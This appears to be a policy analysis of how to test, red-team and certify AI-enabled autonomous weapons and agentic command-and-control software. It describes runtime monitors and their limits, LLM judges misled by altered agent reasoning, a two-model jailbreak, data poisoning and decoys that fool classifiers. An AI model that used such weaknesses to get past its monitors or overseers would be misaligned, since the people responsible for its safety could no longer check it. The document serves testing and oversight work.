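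An enemy can make a weapon fail more often than it did in testing. A failure rate is an average, and the failures may be concentrated in particular conditions. A drone that fails on 1% of flights might do so at random, or it might fail every time it meets one kind of decoy that happened to appear on 1% of its test flights. An enemy who discovered this would use the decoy as widely as possible, and the drone's failure rate would rise far above the tested figure even though the drone hadn't changed. Red teams can look for such weaknesses before the enemy finds them, but they can't think of everything the enemy will.

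### Updates and new environments

The evidence from 299 flights applies only to the software version that flew them. If engineers then retrain the classifier, the Army has, strictly speaking, no flights with the new version. It could fly another 299, but if it retrained the classifier every week, it would need 15,548 flights a year without a failure to keep ruling out a failure rate of 1%.

Even weekly updates may be too slow. John Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that updates to AI may arrive "in hours and days, not months and years". By contrast, he said, the services upgraded older military software every couple of years and could test it in stages each time. He warned that without such rapid updates, an AI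 system would go stale and the enemy would corrupt it. An army therefore can't keep its test results valid simply by freezing the software.

Losing test evidence to a redesign is an old problem. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *test and evaluation* page, the Pentagon's top testing official said in February 2025 that the design of the T-7A, a training aircraft, had changed so much that hundreds of hours flown in prototypes could not count towards judging its effectiveness. Design changes are much easier and more frequent in software.

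Engineers can keep some earlier test results valid after a software change by isolating parts of the code. If the drone's flight controls are separate from its targeting software, a change to one doesn't require testers to recheck everything about the other. The Department of Defense recommends this separation because it lets testers concentrate on safety-critical changes. It helps less with the classifier, since retraining can change how it classifies any picture, including ones it used to get right.

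Some systems could also keep learning in the field. Their software would then change without any update from engineers, and a test result would describe the system only as it was when tested. The department gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Testers might barely notice the change until the vehicle would not cross a ploughed field.

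When a drone's environment changes, its earlier flights only show how it performed in conditions it no longer faces. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, point out that a long war can change the surroundings and even the uniforms that a system learned to recognise. Their broader conclusion, that nobody can reliably control autonomous weapons, rests mostly on invented scenarios, but this narrower problem is well known in machine learning.

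### Simulation checked against live trials

The Pentagon is trying to replace a single test before fielding with evidence from many sources. Its testing office, DOT&E, has written that the complexity of software and AI models "cannot be adequately tested in dedicated operational tests alone". The Department of Defense manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets procedures for operationally testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The 2025 guidebook deals mainly with developmental testing, is not binding, and does not claim that its methods are enough to guarantee success.

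The most obvious way to test a trillion situations is to simulate them. Testers can run the drone's actual software faster than real time, through far more flights than any range could host. In the process the Department of Defense recommends, they start with large batches of cheap simulated trials, often of a single component such as the camera and classifier. These show roughly where the software works and where it fails. The testers then set aside the conditions with clear results and use expensive live flights to test the doubtful ones. If a live flight contradicts the simulation, they correct the simulation and run the batch again.

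Testers can also combine live tests with simulation. A real drone can fly over a field while a computer feeds its sensors simulated tanks and missiles. This lets testers stage an attack by dozens of enemy vehicles without owning them or endangering anyone.

Simulation is much better at finding faults than at proving there are none. If a simulated drone attacks a bus, engineers can investigate the fault before anyone builds a warhead. But a million simulated flights without an error are evidence only of how the drone behaves in the simulation, and live trials are needed to show how closely the simulation matches the real world. The department acknowledges that methods that examine huge numbers of situations must simplify them, while the most realistic tests are too slow and costly to cover many. Engineers also often lack good data on the enemy's equipment, which is what a combat simulation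 needs most.

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran into a version of this problem with a dogfighting program that had easily beaten a human pilot in simulation. DARPA then put the program in a real aircraft with a test pilot aboard who could switch it off. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), told Air & Space Forces Magazine that many of the new manoeuvres that had excited people in simulation led pilots to switch it off in flight.

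The live flights couldn't confirm the simulated results because the pilots ended the tests too early. The pilots may have been right to stop the manoeuvres, or they may have stopped sound tactics because they looked strange. Wallin concluded that developers should involve operators long before operational testing.

*Safe and Effective* (Wallin, CNAS, 2025) recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, so that each programme doesn't have to build its own. This would save money and make results easier to compare. But an error in a shared model, such as one of Russian jamming, would distort the test results of every programme that used it.

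### Designed experiments

Testers can also learn more from each live flight by planning the flights together. In a designed experiment, they vary several conditions at once according to a statistical plan, instead of changing one at a time or repeating the same easy flight. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether there is snow or netting, produce 1,024 combinations, but six carefully chosen flights are enough to include all four combinations of each pair of conditions.

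Six flights would reveal a fault that always appears when, for example, snow and netting occur together, but they could easily miss one that also needs low sun. Plans like this rely on most faults coming from one or two conditions rather than a rare combination of many. That has been a useful assumption in ordinary software testing, but nobody has established that it holds for learned systems. The six flights also wouldn't measure how often the drone fails, because testers chose them for variety and not in proportion to how often each situation occurs in war.

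The Department of Defense also recommends testing in sequence, with each round planned from the results of the last. It further recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine new results with what testers already believed. If last month's classifier did well, the Army could use that result to justify fewer test flights for this month's. This is the most promising way to reduce the burden of constant updates, but it relies on the assumption that the two versions behave alike, and retraining puts that assumption in doubt.

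Even a well-designed test can't show that a weapon is reliable if it measures the wrong thing. CNAS warns that technical scores may not correlate directly with performance in operations. The drone's classifier might correctly label 99% of stored pictures and still do badly in combat if the 1% it mislabelled showed the lorries that most often drive past tanks.

### Continuous testing

In the older approach, the contractor tests first, then the government's developmental testers, then its operational testers, and each group largely finishes before the next begins. Continuous testing merges these stages under a single team, which tests from the earliest design work, reruns automated tests whenever the software changes, and keeps collecting data after fielding.

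Rerunning a stored library of test cases is most useful for catching regressions, meaning things that used to work and no longer do. If a new version of the classifier starts mistaking tractors for tanks, stored pictures of tractors can reveal this within minutes. But the library can't reveal mistakes about things it doesn't contain, and testers can add a case for an unexpected failure only after the failure has happened.

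Field data can fill some gaps, but it is hard to collect from one-way attack drones. The Army's drone flies out of contact and destroys itself when it attacks, so if it hits a bus, nobody may find out unless another aircraft is watching. Testers are more likely to hear about successes than about wrong targets hit in enemy territory, so the record may make the weapon look more reliable than it is.

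Shanahan suggested doing some of the testing at the front. He argued that during a war, units can't always send software back to a central test facility, so a few soldiers might earn a special qualification to test AI themselves. They would know the local conditions better than testers at a distant range. But they would also be testing weapons that their own unit badly wanted to use, which is a reason to keep some independent check on their results.

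*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the GAO found the Pentagon's department-wide policies weren't fully consistent with leading practices. These practices include involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds and using digital twins, which are detailed virtual copies of a system. The Pentagon concedes that current policy doesn't always support continuous testing and that merging the work of contractors, testers and trainers may be harder than it hopes.

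### Runtime assurance

All the methods described so far try to predict what a weapon will do. With runtime assurance, engineers instead add a second, simpler program, called a monitor, that checks the weapon's behaviour while it operates and can override it. The main software may be too complicated to analyse, but the monitor follows fixed rules. If the drone is about to leave its ten-kilometre square, or is still searching after its time has run out, the monitor cancels the attack and puts the drone into a safe mode.

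The monitor makes testing much easier. Testers have to show that it always stops the learned software from leaving the square, instead of showing that the software would never leave without it. The monitor is small enough to test thoroughly or perhaps to verify mathematically. The Department of Defense accepts that a weapon with a validated monitor needs less evidence for certification. The monitor also makes the tests safer, so engineers can try riskier manoeuvres.

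But a monitor can only enforce limits that it can measure. Time, height and fuel are easy to measure. Position is harder if the enemy jams satellite navigation. The most important limit, "don't attack civilians", is harder still, because the monitor would need its own classifier to tell a bus from a troop carrier, and that classifier would have the same problems as the one it checks. A second classifier could still help if it made different mistakes from the first, but testers would have to demonstrate that too.

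Engineers must also decide what the safe mode is. For a drone over open country, giving up the attack is usually safe. For a gun that defends a ship against missiles, stopping fire at the wrong moment could get the crew killed. The department lists defining these safety boundaries as a significant challenge, along with the extra computing power and testing that the monitor requires.

### Certification task by task

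The armed forces qualify new pilots for one kind of mission at a time. The Department of Defense proposes certifying autonomous systems in the same way, for specific tasks and conditions. The Army might first approve its drone for use against armoured vehicles in open country by day, and later consider using it in woods, in towns or at night.

This helps with the central statistical problem, because a narrow task has fewer conditions and testers can imitate them better. It also lets the Army field something useful before it has solved the hardest cases. But each extension needs its own evidence. To rule out a 1% failure rate separately for each of ten tasks, the Army would need 2,990 flights in total without a failure.

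A certificate for open country also gives little assurance if units then use the drone in towns. Soldiers have good reasons to use weapons beyond their intended purpose. American crews learned to hit moving vehicles with the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for targets such as buildings, and this made the bomb more useful. But those crews could watch the target and correct their methods. A drone outside its certified conditions would have to operate without that human correction, so commanders would need firm rules about where they may launch it, or a monitor that prevents it from operating elsewhere.

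### Assurance cases

No single method can show whether a weapon is ready, so testers must combine results from several. The guidebook recommends doing this with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a particular use. It includes a claim about what must be true, for instance that in open country by day, the drone will attack something other than an armoured vehicle on fewer than one flight in 1,000. The evidence might include simulated flights, live flights and tests of the monitor. The argument explains why this evidence supports the claim about how the drone will behave in war.

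To build the case, engineers break a large claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to test. They also look for "defeaters", facts that would undermine the argument, such as every tank used in testing being American. Writing this down shows officials what they are relying on and makes assumptions easier for a reviewer to challenge, though it doesn't make the drone any safer. The Department of Defense warns that such cases take a lot of work and that it can be hard to judge how much overall confidence they justify.

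### A review of 240 testing practices

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines the argument part of the assurance case for AI agents. An AI agent is software, built around a large AI model, that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own tools and sources. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing when it launched Agent Network, its battle-management project, in June 2026, and the review examines how far such a promise can be kept.

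The review covers command and control, not weapons, and excludes classical machine learning. Several of the problems it describes don't apply to a drone with a fixed classifier that retains nothing between flights. The review is more relevant to software that proposes or assigns targets to many weapons. Bondar and Mande want Directive 3000.09 to cover such software.

The researchers screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO sources, and extracted 240 testing practices. For each method, they identified the assumptions behind it about the system under test, keeping only those that the description stated or directly implied. They also interviewed a dozen experts found through personal contacts. They ended up with eight assumptions, all of which are less likely to hold for AI agents.

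| Testers assume that | AI agents weaken this because |
|---|---|
| They can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | Agents devise new actions as they go |
| They know what inputs the system will receive | Agents choose which sources to consult |
| The connected tools and platforms are fixed before deployment | Agents can gain new tools and helpers afterwards |
| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Early variations affect later steps, and memory can carry over between runs |
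| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Stored memory alters behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | Agents reorder priorities as the situation changes |
| Tested parts are a guide to the whole | Agents pass each other improvised messages, often in ordinary language |
| A person can understand and stop the system | Agents change over time, delegate work and leave less time to intervene |

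One of the researchers' hypothetical cases shows why the assumption about classes matters. An agent proposes to move a maintenance unit between support areas and to move the unit protecting the main attack, which would leave the attack exposed an hour before it began. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both moves under "reassign a unit" and might check only the harmless one.

The formula for n assumes that repeated trials are independent. If an agent remembers earlier trials, 299 runs aren't 299 independent pieces of evidence, so the Army can't simply count them. Long tasks also make reliability harder to prove. Even if an agent got each step right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete only about 61% of 50-step tasks without a mistake. In practice, an early error can cause later ones, so testers can't calculate the reliability of the whole task from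 the reliability of each step.

Combining agents can create failures that none of them shows alone. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe outputs 43% of the time by using two models together, though each model produced them less than 3% of the time when attacked separately. The result shows that testing components separately doesn't establish that they are reliable together, but it doesn't predict how often a military system would fail, because the attacker chose the combination deliberately.

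### What testing can still support

The researchers conclude that the public record doesn't support broad claims about how a whole agent system will behave. They set out ten narrower claims that better methods might support. These concern the first seven assumptions. They left human supervision for later work because studying it requires experiments with operators.

Some of the claims resemble methods in the guidebook. Testers can define a limited mission, such as planning supply routes for one brigade, and sample situations within it. Engineers can turn critical limits into rules that a separate program checks before each action. For example, a rule might forbid an agent to pass a target to a weapon without a named officer's approval. The program can enforce a rule that concrete, but "follow the commander's intent" is too vague for it to check.

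Testers can also judge all the steps an agent took instead of just its final answer. An agent might recommend a legitimate target after consulting a forged report, and a tester who looked only at the recommendation would count this as a success. Checking the steps by hand in thousands of runs takes a lot of work, so some developers use another AI model as the judge. But in one study the researchers cite, altering an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. The researchers consider such judges better suited to sorting results for human review than to certifying a system.

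Finally, testers can run the same task many times and measure how much the results vary. This gives them a baseline, though it doesn't prove that the agent is reliable. If its behaviour later moves outside the normal range, they have grounds to investigate. They might keep a frozen copy of the approved system, feed it a sample of live missions and compare its answers with those of the fielded version, which has accumulated weeks of memory.

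Richard and colleagues therefore treat fielding as a decision that officials must keep making. Approval would expire under stated conditions, such as a new tool or a measured shift in behaviour, and a named authority would be responsible for any remaining uncertainty. Officials could use such conditions to decide in advance which changes to the Army's drone are substantial enough to require new approval under Directive 3000.09.

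Nobody has validated the proposals in military command, and many come from recent preprints or from other industries. The researchers also inferred the weaknesses of existing methods from published descriptions instead of trying the methods on a working system, and classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Nobody has established how large a change in a system's behaviour should cancel its approval. If officials set the threshold too low, they would keep withdrawing approval from a sound system because of ordinary variation, and if they set it too high, they would notice a failing one late.

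## What do red-teaming and minimum requirements add?

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes how US Marines fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. A camera like that could pass many tests in which people walked past it normally. Steckler doesn't mention how many times the Marines tried, so we can't tell from the story how easy the camera was to fool.

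Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, wants the Pentagon to hire staff dedicated to red-teaming autonomous systems and to set minimum standards that a system must meet before it enters service. Red-teaming helps testers find out how a weapon fails, and setting minimum standards means deciding in advance which failures should keep it out of service.

### How a red team works

A red team starts with a failure, such as the Army's drone attacking a bus or flying past a tank, and looks for any practical way to cause it. Testers who check a weapon against a specification instead choose the conditions first, run the weapon through them and count the failures. The red team produces a list of weaknesses, ideally noting how much time, money and inside knowledge each one took to exploit.

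Nathaniel Bastian, who manages AI security research at DARPA, told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that people concentrate too much on the AI model itself. An enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data and the communications. For the Army's drone, a red team might examine:

- **Sensors:** whether smoke, low sun or netting makes the camera miss tanks or see tanks that aren't there.
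- **Training data:** where the pictures came from, and whether an outsider could have altered or mislabelled them.
- **Communications:** what the drone does with a late, garbled or false message.
- **The operator's interface:** whether the screen keeps showing the last picture after the link drops, so that the crew launches a drone at a scene that has changed.

Red teams can copy many of their tactics from real armies. Russian and Ukrainian troops use inflatable and plywood decoys, fake bunkers, smokescreens and cloaks that hide body heat, according to Steckler. China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt enemy data and exploit weaknesses in algorithms.

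### SABER and TORVICE

In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) told prospective contractors in March 2025 that the Pentagon had a six-phase process for testing cybersecurity but no equivalent for attacks on AI. The department also had no proper guidelines for certifying and using AI red teams, and no test grounds for them. SABER is a two-year DARPA programme to build a model AI red team. The team was to spend nine months attacking a self-driving ground vehicle and another nine attacking a drone, with four experiments in each period.

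DARPA planned to score the team's effectiveness, R, with this formula:

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its average speed when left alone. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each converted to a common scale. The three θs are weights that add up to one. A team scores higher if it slows the vehicle more, or prepares the attack faster or more cheaply.

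Suppose the weights are equal and an attack halves the vehicle's speed, so that P is 0.5, with T at 0.4 and C at 0.3. R is then 2.5. If the team finds a way to do the same damage at half the cost, R rises 14%, to about 2.86. That would beat DARPA's 10% goal for the second experiment, even though the attack would slow the vehicle no more than before. Rewarding cheap attacks makes sense because an enemy is more likely to use them. But R mainly measures the red team, and an official deciding whether to buy the vehicle would need to see P separately.

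DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results from SABER by early December 2026. The programme was probably still running, since Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract in February. Some of the work is classified, so the most useful findings may never become public. DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, describes the security risks of AI on the battlefield as largely unknown.

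In an earlier trial, known as TORVICE, British and American robotic ground vehicles carried out missions in South Australia in late 2023 while Australian scientists attacked them with electronic warfare, lasers and interference with satellite navigation. The vehicles were unarmed, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2024). *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* (Cooper, 2024) quotes a Pentagon official who called the trial "rigorous red teaming", but gives no figures on how often the attacks worked.

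TORVICE also seems to have had a narrower scope than SABER. Its attacks mostly disrupted signals and sensors, whereas SABER leaves out ordinary jamming and looks for ways to make the AI itself misjudge what it sees. Such misjudgments are the greater danger for a weapon that chooses its own targets.

### What a red team can't prove

If a red team gets the drone to attack a bus, it has proved that the drone can fail in that way. Officials learn much less when the team doesn't succeed, because it may have lacked time, skill or imagination. They also can't calculate a failure rate from the team's attempts, because those aren't a random sample of wartime situations.

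The result also depends on how much the team knows about the system it attacks. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA planned to give SABER's team different amounts of information to see how much difference this makes. A team that knows too little may miss a weakness that an enemy spy would find, while a team that knows everything may find attacks that no enemy could carry out. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most published attacks on AI are of the second kind because the researchers worked in laboratories with full control of the data and access to the AI's inner workings.

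Fixing one weakness can create another. In a case Steckler describes, engineers trained self-driving vehicles on crash data, and the vehicles learned to swerve so violently that they crashed more often. A red team therefore needs to test the system again after each important repair.

Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, worries that developers might hide faults to protect a project. In February 2007, six F-22 fighters were crossing the Pacific when their navigation, fuel systems and some of their communications failed at the international date line. The aircraft got home and engineers soon fixed the software. Wood asks what would have happened if the manufacturer had known about the fault and feared that admitting it would end the project. It could have kept the aircraft away from the date line until a war required them to cross it. A drone maker would face the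 same temptation. That is a good reason for a red team to report to someone outside the programme, and for officials to treat a discovered fault first as something to repair.

### What a minimum requirement has to state

A red team may find that the drone mistakes tractors for tanks in thick smoke, but someone still has to decide whether that should keep the drone out of service. It is better to decide this in a minimum capability requirement, before the Army has spent money on the drone and wants to use it.

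CNAS recommends that the Pentagon turn its broad principles for AI, such as "equitability", into performance measures that testers can check. Words like "reliable" are also too vague to test directly. The table uses invented figures to show how the Army might rewrite some vague requirements for its drone.

| Subject | Too vague to test | Testable |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Destroy enemy armour | Attack tanks and tracked troop carriers, and no other vehicles |
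| Environment | All conditions | Open country by day, at least 2 km visibility, with jamming, netting and decoys |
| Errors | Highly accurate | Attacks anything else on fewer than 1 flight in 1,000, and finds a tank on at least 8 flights in 10 when one is there |
| Confidence | Thoroughly tested | 95% confidence in both error figures, for the software version that units will receive |
| Lost link | Fails safely | Searches for no more than 20 minutes inside its assigned square, then crashes in a preselected empty spot |

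The requirement needs two error figures because a drone could meet a limit on wrong attacks by never attacking, or a limit on missed tanks by attacking everything. The confidence figure determines how much testing the Army must pay for, which here would be about 3,000 flights without a wrong attack. The rule for a lost link is especially important because this drone is supposed to lose contact soon after launch.

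### Why the false-alarm rate matters so much

A precise requirement can still mislead if it measures errors against the wrong total. Suppose the drone's camera sees 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military vehicles. Its detector finds 95% of the vehicles and mislabels 1% of the other objects as military vehicles.

The detector correctly flags 95 vehicles, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 other objects, which is 99. Only 95 of its 194 alerts, or 49%, are right. Its maker could still honestly advertise it as 99% accurate, because it labels almost 99% of all the objects correctly, even though most of its alerts are wrong.

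The general formula is:

share of alerts that are right = dV / (dV + fN)

V is the number of military vehicles, N is the number of other objects, d is the share of vehicles the detector finds, and f is its false-alarm rate.

| Vehicles among 10,000 objects | Share of vehicles found | False-alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
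| 100 | 100% | 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 9.9 | 91% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% greatly reduces the share of alerts that are wrong, whereas finding every vehicle barely changes it. But if the drone then moves to an area with only a tenth as many military vehicles, about half its alerts are wrong again, even with the same detector. The requirement therefore has to describe the environment, including how common real targets are. If a weapon dives on the first thing it recognises, a false alert can lead it to attack the wrong target.

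The Army could require two alerts before an attack. If the mistakes were independent, the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag an ordinary object twice only 0.01% of the time, and about 99% of its double alerts would be right. It would still find 90% of the vehicles. But a tractor that looks like a tank in one picture will probably look like a tank in the next. A different sensor, such as a heat camera, is more likely to catch the mistake.

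If an enemy also puts out 100 decoys, and the better detector flags them as often as it flags real tanks, the share of correct alerts falls from 91% to about 48%. Attacking a decoy wastes a drone, while attacking a bus kills people, so the Army should set a separate limit for each kind of mistake.

### Technology readiness and interoperability

Steckler also wants minimum technology readiness levels, which run from basic scientific principles at level 1 to a system proven in real operations at level 9. At level 6, engineers have demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment, such as a test range that resembles the battlefield. At level 7, they have demonstrated one in an operational environment.

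A minimum readiness level can stop the Army from buying something that has only worked in a laboratory. That risk is real, since GAO found in its 2026 review of major weapons that the Pentagon had used a faster buying route for critical technologies that were still immature, according to Executive Gov. But a readiness level doesn't measure how often a weapon makes mistakes. A drone could reach level 7 with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and retraining its classifier could change that rate without changing the official level.

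Interoperability standards set out how systems exchange data. They matter for safety because a drone that can't read another system's messages may not receive a warning that friendly troops have moved into its search area. From May to August 2026, the US Army's Operation Jailbreak brought companies together to connect their drones, sensors, weapons and command software. The first event involved 50 companies and the last 70, according to Military Times' *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy* (2026). Within 30 days of the first event, the Army had begun issuing some of the new connections to troops in the Middle East.

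The Army said the effort proved that systems from different makers can exchange data in real time, but this doesn't show that the data are accurate. If a sensor misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier, a good connection spreads the error to more weapons more quickly. A new connection also gives an enemy another way to break into the systems, so a requirement to connect systems should come with a requirement to test them together.

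To check whether a system meets any of these standards, the government needs to know how it works. Steckler recommends requiring technical data packages, the design documents and data that a company hands over with its product. Without them, testers may have to take the company's word for which parts of a drone have changed.

### The end of JCIDS

Until 2025, the Pentagon approved requirements through a central process, the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). A service wrote down what it needed and how well the new system had to perform, and a council of senior officers from across the services reviewed the document. According to *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, DAU's guide for Pentagon buyers, the approved needs and performance figures then became the basis for buying the weapon.

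Few people defended the speed of the Joint Staff's requirements process. Patt and Greenwalt, two think-tank analysts, calculated that validating a requirement took more than 800 days. A requirement for drone software could be out of date before anyone approved it. GAO had found that none of the documents it checked met the Joint Staff's nominal review time of 103 days, and that the Joint Staff lacked reliable data on how long reviews took.

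Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the end of JCIDS on 20 August 2025. A version of the order dated 7 November, the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), tells the council to stop approving the services' requirements, as far as the law allows. Each service now approves its own, and the council instead ranks the military's most important problems each year. A new engineering group works with companies on experiments to solve those problems. The few documents that still need a joint review should get an answer within 15 days, after one round of comments.

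The change lets the services adjust a requirement when the enemy does something new, and it lets companies show officials a working product before anyone writes a long document about it. The engineering group is also responsible for making the services' systems work together. The new process could produce better requirements than JCIDS did, since a figure based on an experiment is usually more useful than one a committee negotiated.

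But the Pentagon also lost an outside check on the figures each service chooses. Steckler calls JCIDS slow but clarifying, and warns that without minimum standards, companies may not know what to build and officials may not know what to buy. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025), a service official asked whether the department was now "moving faster in the right direction". The services have taken time to fill the gap. The US Air Force's *Interim Air Force Guidance for Requirements Process* (2026) is dated 10 July, almost 11 months after the original order.

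The order does not forbid minimum requirements, and Directive 3000.09 still calls for minimum thresholds for autonomous weapons. The greater risk is that nobody protects these minimums, because the order asks the services to give buyers more freedom to trade performance for faster delivery or lower cost. That freedom is sensible for a drone's range or top speed, but a limit on the rate of attacks on civilian vehicles is no longer a minimum requirement if buyers can trade it away.

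### Better than what?

Someone also has to decide how to set the numbers in minimum requirements. One popular approach is to require a machine to do better than a human, which works well when both can do the same measurable task. DARPA's robotic ground vehicles now drive off-road at least as fast as any human driver could, although a person still approves every attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. In an Air Force planning experiment, machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than teams of people, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. Those figures measure speed and quantity but don't show whether the options were good, and a commander needs only one good option.

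The comparison for target recognition depends heavily on which human the Army picks. An expert studying a clear photograph sets a much higher standard than a tired soldier with a flickering screen. Armies also rarely have good figures on how often their own people choose the wrong target.

The other difficulty is volume. Steckler cites an intelligence official who said that image-recognition software had raised the number of targets the US military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude had raised it to 5,000. Suppose that people process 100 targets a day and wrongly identify one in 50, or two a day. Software with half that error rate would make 50 mistakes a day at 5,000 targets, so it would do more harm than people despite being more accurate.

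A second possibility is to require the new weapon to be as good as the one it replaces. This has a strong practical case, because if the Army rejects the drone for making too many mistakes, its troops may fire unguided shells at the same field, with worse results for anyone living nearby. Steckler cites CSIS figures suggesting that AI guidance raises the share of Ukrainian drones that reach their targets from about 10–20% to 70–80%. At the middle of those ranges, a unit needs between one and two drones to reach a target instead of about seven. But these drones mostly pursue targets that a pilot has already chosen, so the figures don't measure how well a machine would choose. The comparison with the old weapon is also not useful if commanders use the new one where they would never have used the old one, such as in a town.

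An absolute limit, such as one wrong attack in 1,000 flights, avoids these problems. Testers can check it without measuring how often human soldiers or old weapons make mistakes, and it doesn't get looser if those mistakes are common. But somebody has to choose the number, since the law of war doesn't supply one, and a limit that is too strict could block a weapon that would have spared civilians.

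The Army would do best to set an absolute limit on how often its drone attacks civilians and friendly troops, and to compare the drone with existing weapons on range, cost and tanks destroyed. It should also estimate how often existing weapons hit civilians and friendly troops. If that rate exceeds the limit, the Army has grounds for an exception, which it should record as one.

### Do fixed requirements freeze old designs?

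Critics of formal requirements can point to Ukraine, where many drones now trail a fibre-optic cable to get around radio jamming. A requirement that every drone carry a jam-resistant radio would have excluded these drones. Units have also lowered the quality of the video their drones send back because this makes them harder to detect, and requiring sharp video would have got some of those units killed.

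Both of these imaginary requirements specify a design, but the Army could instead require that an operator keep control of the drone under jamming and correctly identify a tank at a stated distance. Cable-guided drones could meet the first standard as easily as radio-controlled ones, and units could lower the video quality as long as operators still met the second.

Even a requirement about results can become outdated when the enemy changes its vehicles or a new sensor makes much lower error rates possible. CNAS recommends that programme managers keep revising their performance measures with testers and operators, as companies do when they develop AI. But managers might relax a limit because their drone has just failed to meet it. They could guard against this by fixing the limit before each round of tests and having someone outside the programme approve any change. A commander who urgently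 needs a drone that falls short could still ask for an exception, but the next drone would have to meet the original limit.

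## Do testing and review delay fielding?

If the Army sets a limit on how often its drone may attack the wrong target, it has to fly enough tests to check that limit, and the flights take time. Critics of testing usually go further, arguing either that testing is the cause of delays in fielding or that troops would get usable weapons sooner with less of it. People often treat evidence for one of these three claims as proof of the others, but testing can take a long time without delaying fielding.

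If the Army's range can handle ten drone flights a day, the 299 flights needed to rule out a 1% failure rate would take 30 working days, or six weeks. Those flights would delay fielding by six weeks if finished drones are sitting in crates, but not at all if the factory is still waiting three months for motors. If the drone mistakes a tractor for a target on the fourth day, the Army might spend three months retraining the classifier and then start the flights again. The schedule would show that the test phase overran by months, but without the tests, units would have received the drone sooner with the fault still in it.

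### How much of a programme is testing?

Steckler cites a RAND report that put testing at 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons. These shares are large, but they don't measure time. Tests that run alongside design work can be expensive without delaying fielding.

J. Michael Gilmore, who directed the Pentagon testing office at the time, gives a much smaller figure in *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition*. He reviewed 78 programmes and found that operational testing added an average of 0.65% to the total cost of acquiring a system. Only seven programmes spent more than 1.5%. These figures don't conflict with RAND's. RAND compared the cost of all testing with the cost of development alone, while Gilmore compared the cost of operational testing with the total cost, including production. He also found that the share was highest for cheap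 systems and for those whose test articles were expensive or were used up in testing. The Army's drone is cheap and may not survive its trials, so its share will probably be higher than 0.65%.

The best-known example of a long wait is the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter that watches for targets. After an urgent request from the field, the Navy awarded Northrop Grumman a $262 million contract for it in 2012. The helicopter first flew a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. Steckler attributes the six years between first flight and clearance to continuous development and to operational and safety assessments, so testing accounts for only part of the delay.

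DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays 2017 Update* (2018) gives a fuller history that includes the earlier MQ-8B. By then, the decision to begin full-rate production had slipped more than ten years. The MQ-8B went about 15 hours between failures that would spoil a mission, half the required 30, and it gave a false alarm every 48 minutes, when the limit was one every four hours. Its software needed nine major versions instead of the planned four. The Navy later switched to the MQ-8C, and the ships meant to carry it weren't available for trials.

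Meanwhile, the Navy was already using the aircraft. It sent MQ-8Bs to Afghanistan from 2011 to 2014 and kept others at sea almost continuously. These early deployments got priority for spare parts and helped delay the operational test. The MQ-8C was not a lasting success despite the long wait for it. A series of accidents in 2020 grounded the fleet for months, and in 2024 the Navy decided to retire it.

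### The testing office's own count

Gilmore also examined 67 major programmes that had fallen significantly behind schedule or gone badly over budget. In 56, the system had performed poorly in tests. In eight, testers had trouble running the tests, for instance because no range was available. Only one delay came from the test alone. The Army postponed the trial of a battlefield computer network for a year because the unit due to test it had deployed.

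DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays 2014 Update* (2014) extended the count to 115 programmes that had been delayed by at least six months. Most delays had more than one cause, so the totals for each cause add up to more than 115.

| Cause that contributed to the delay | Programmes | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor performance discovered in testing | 87 | 76% | Soldiers couldn't operate a networked munition |
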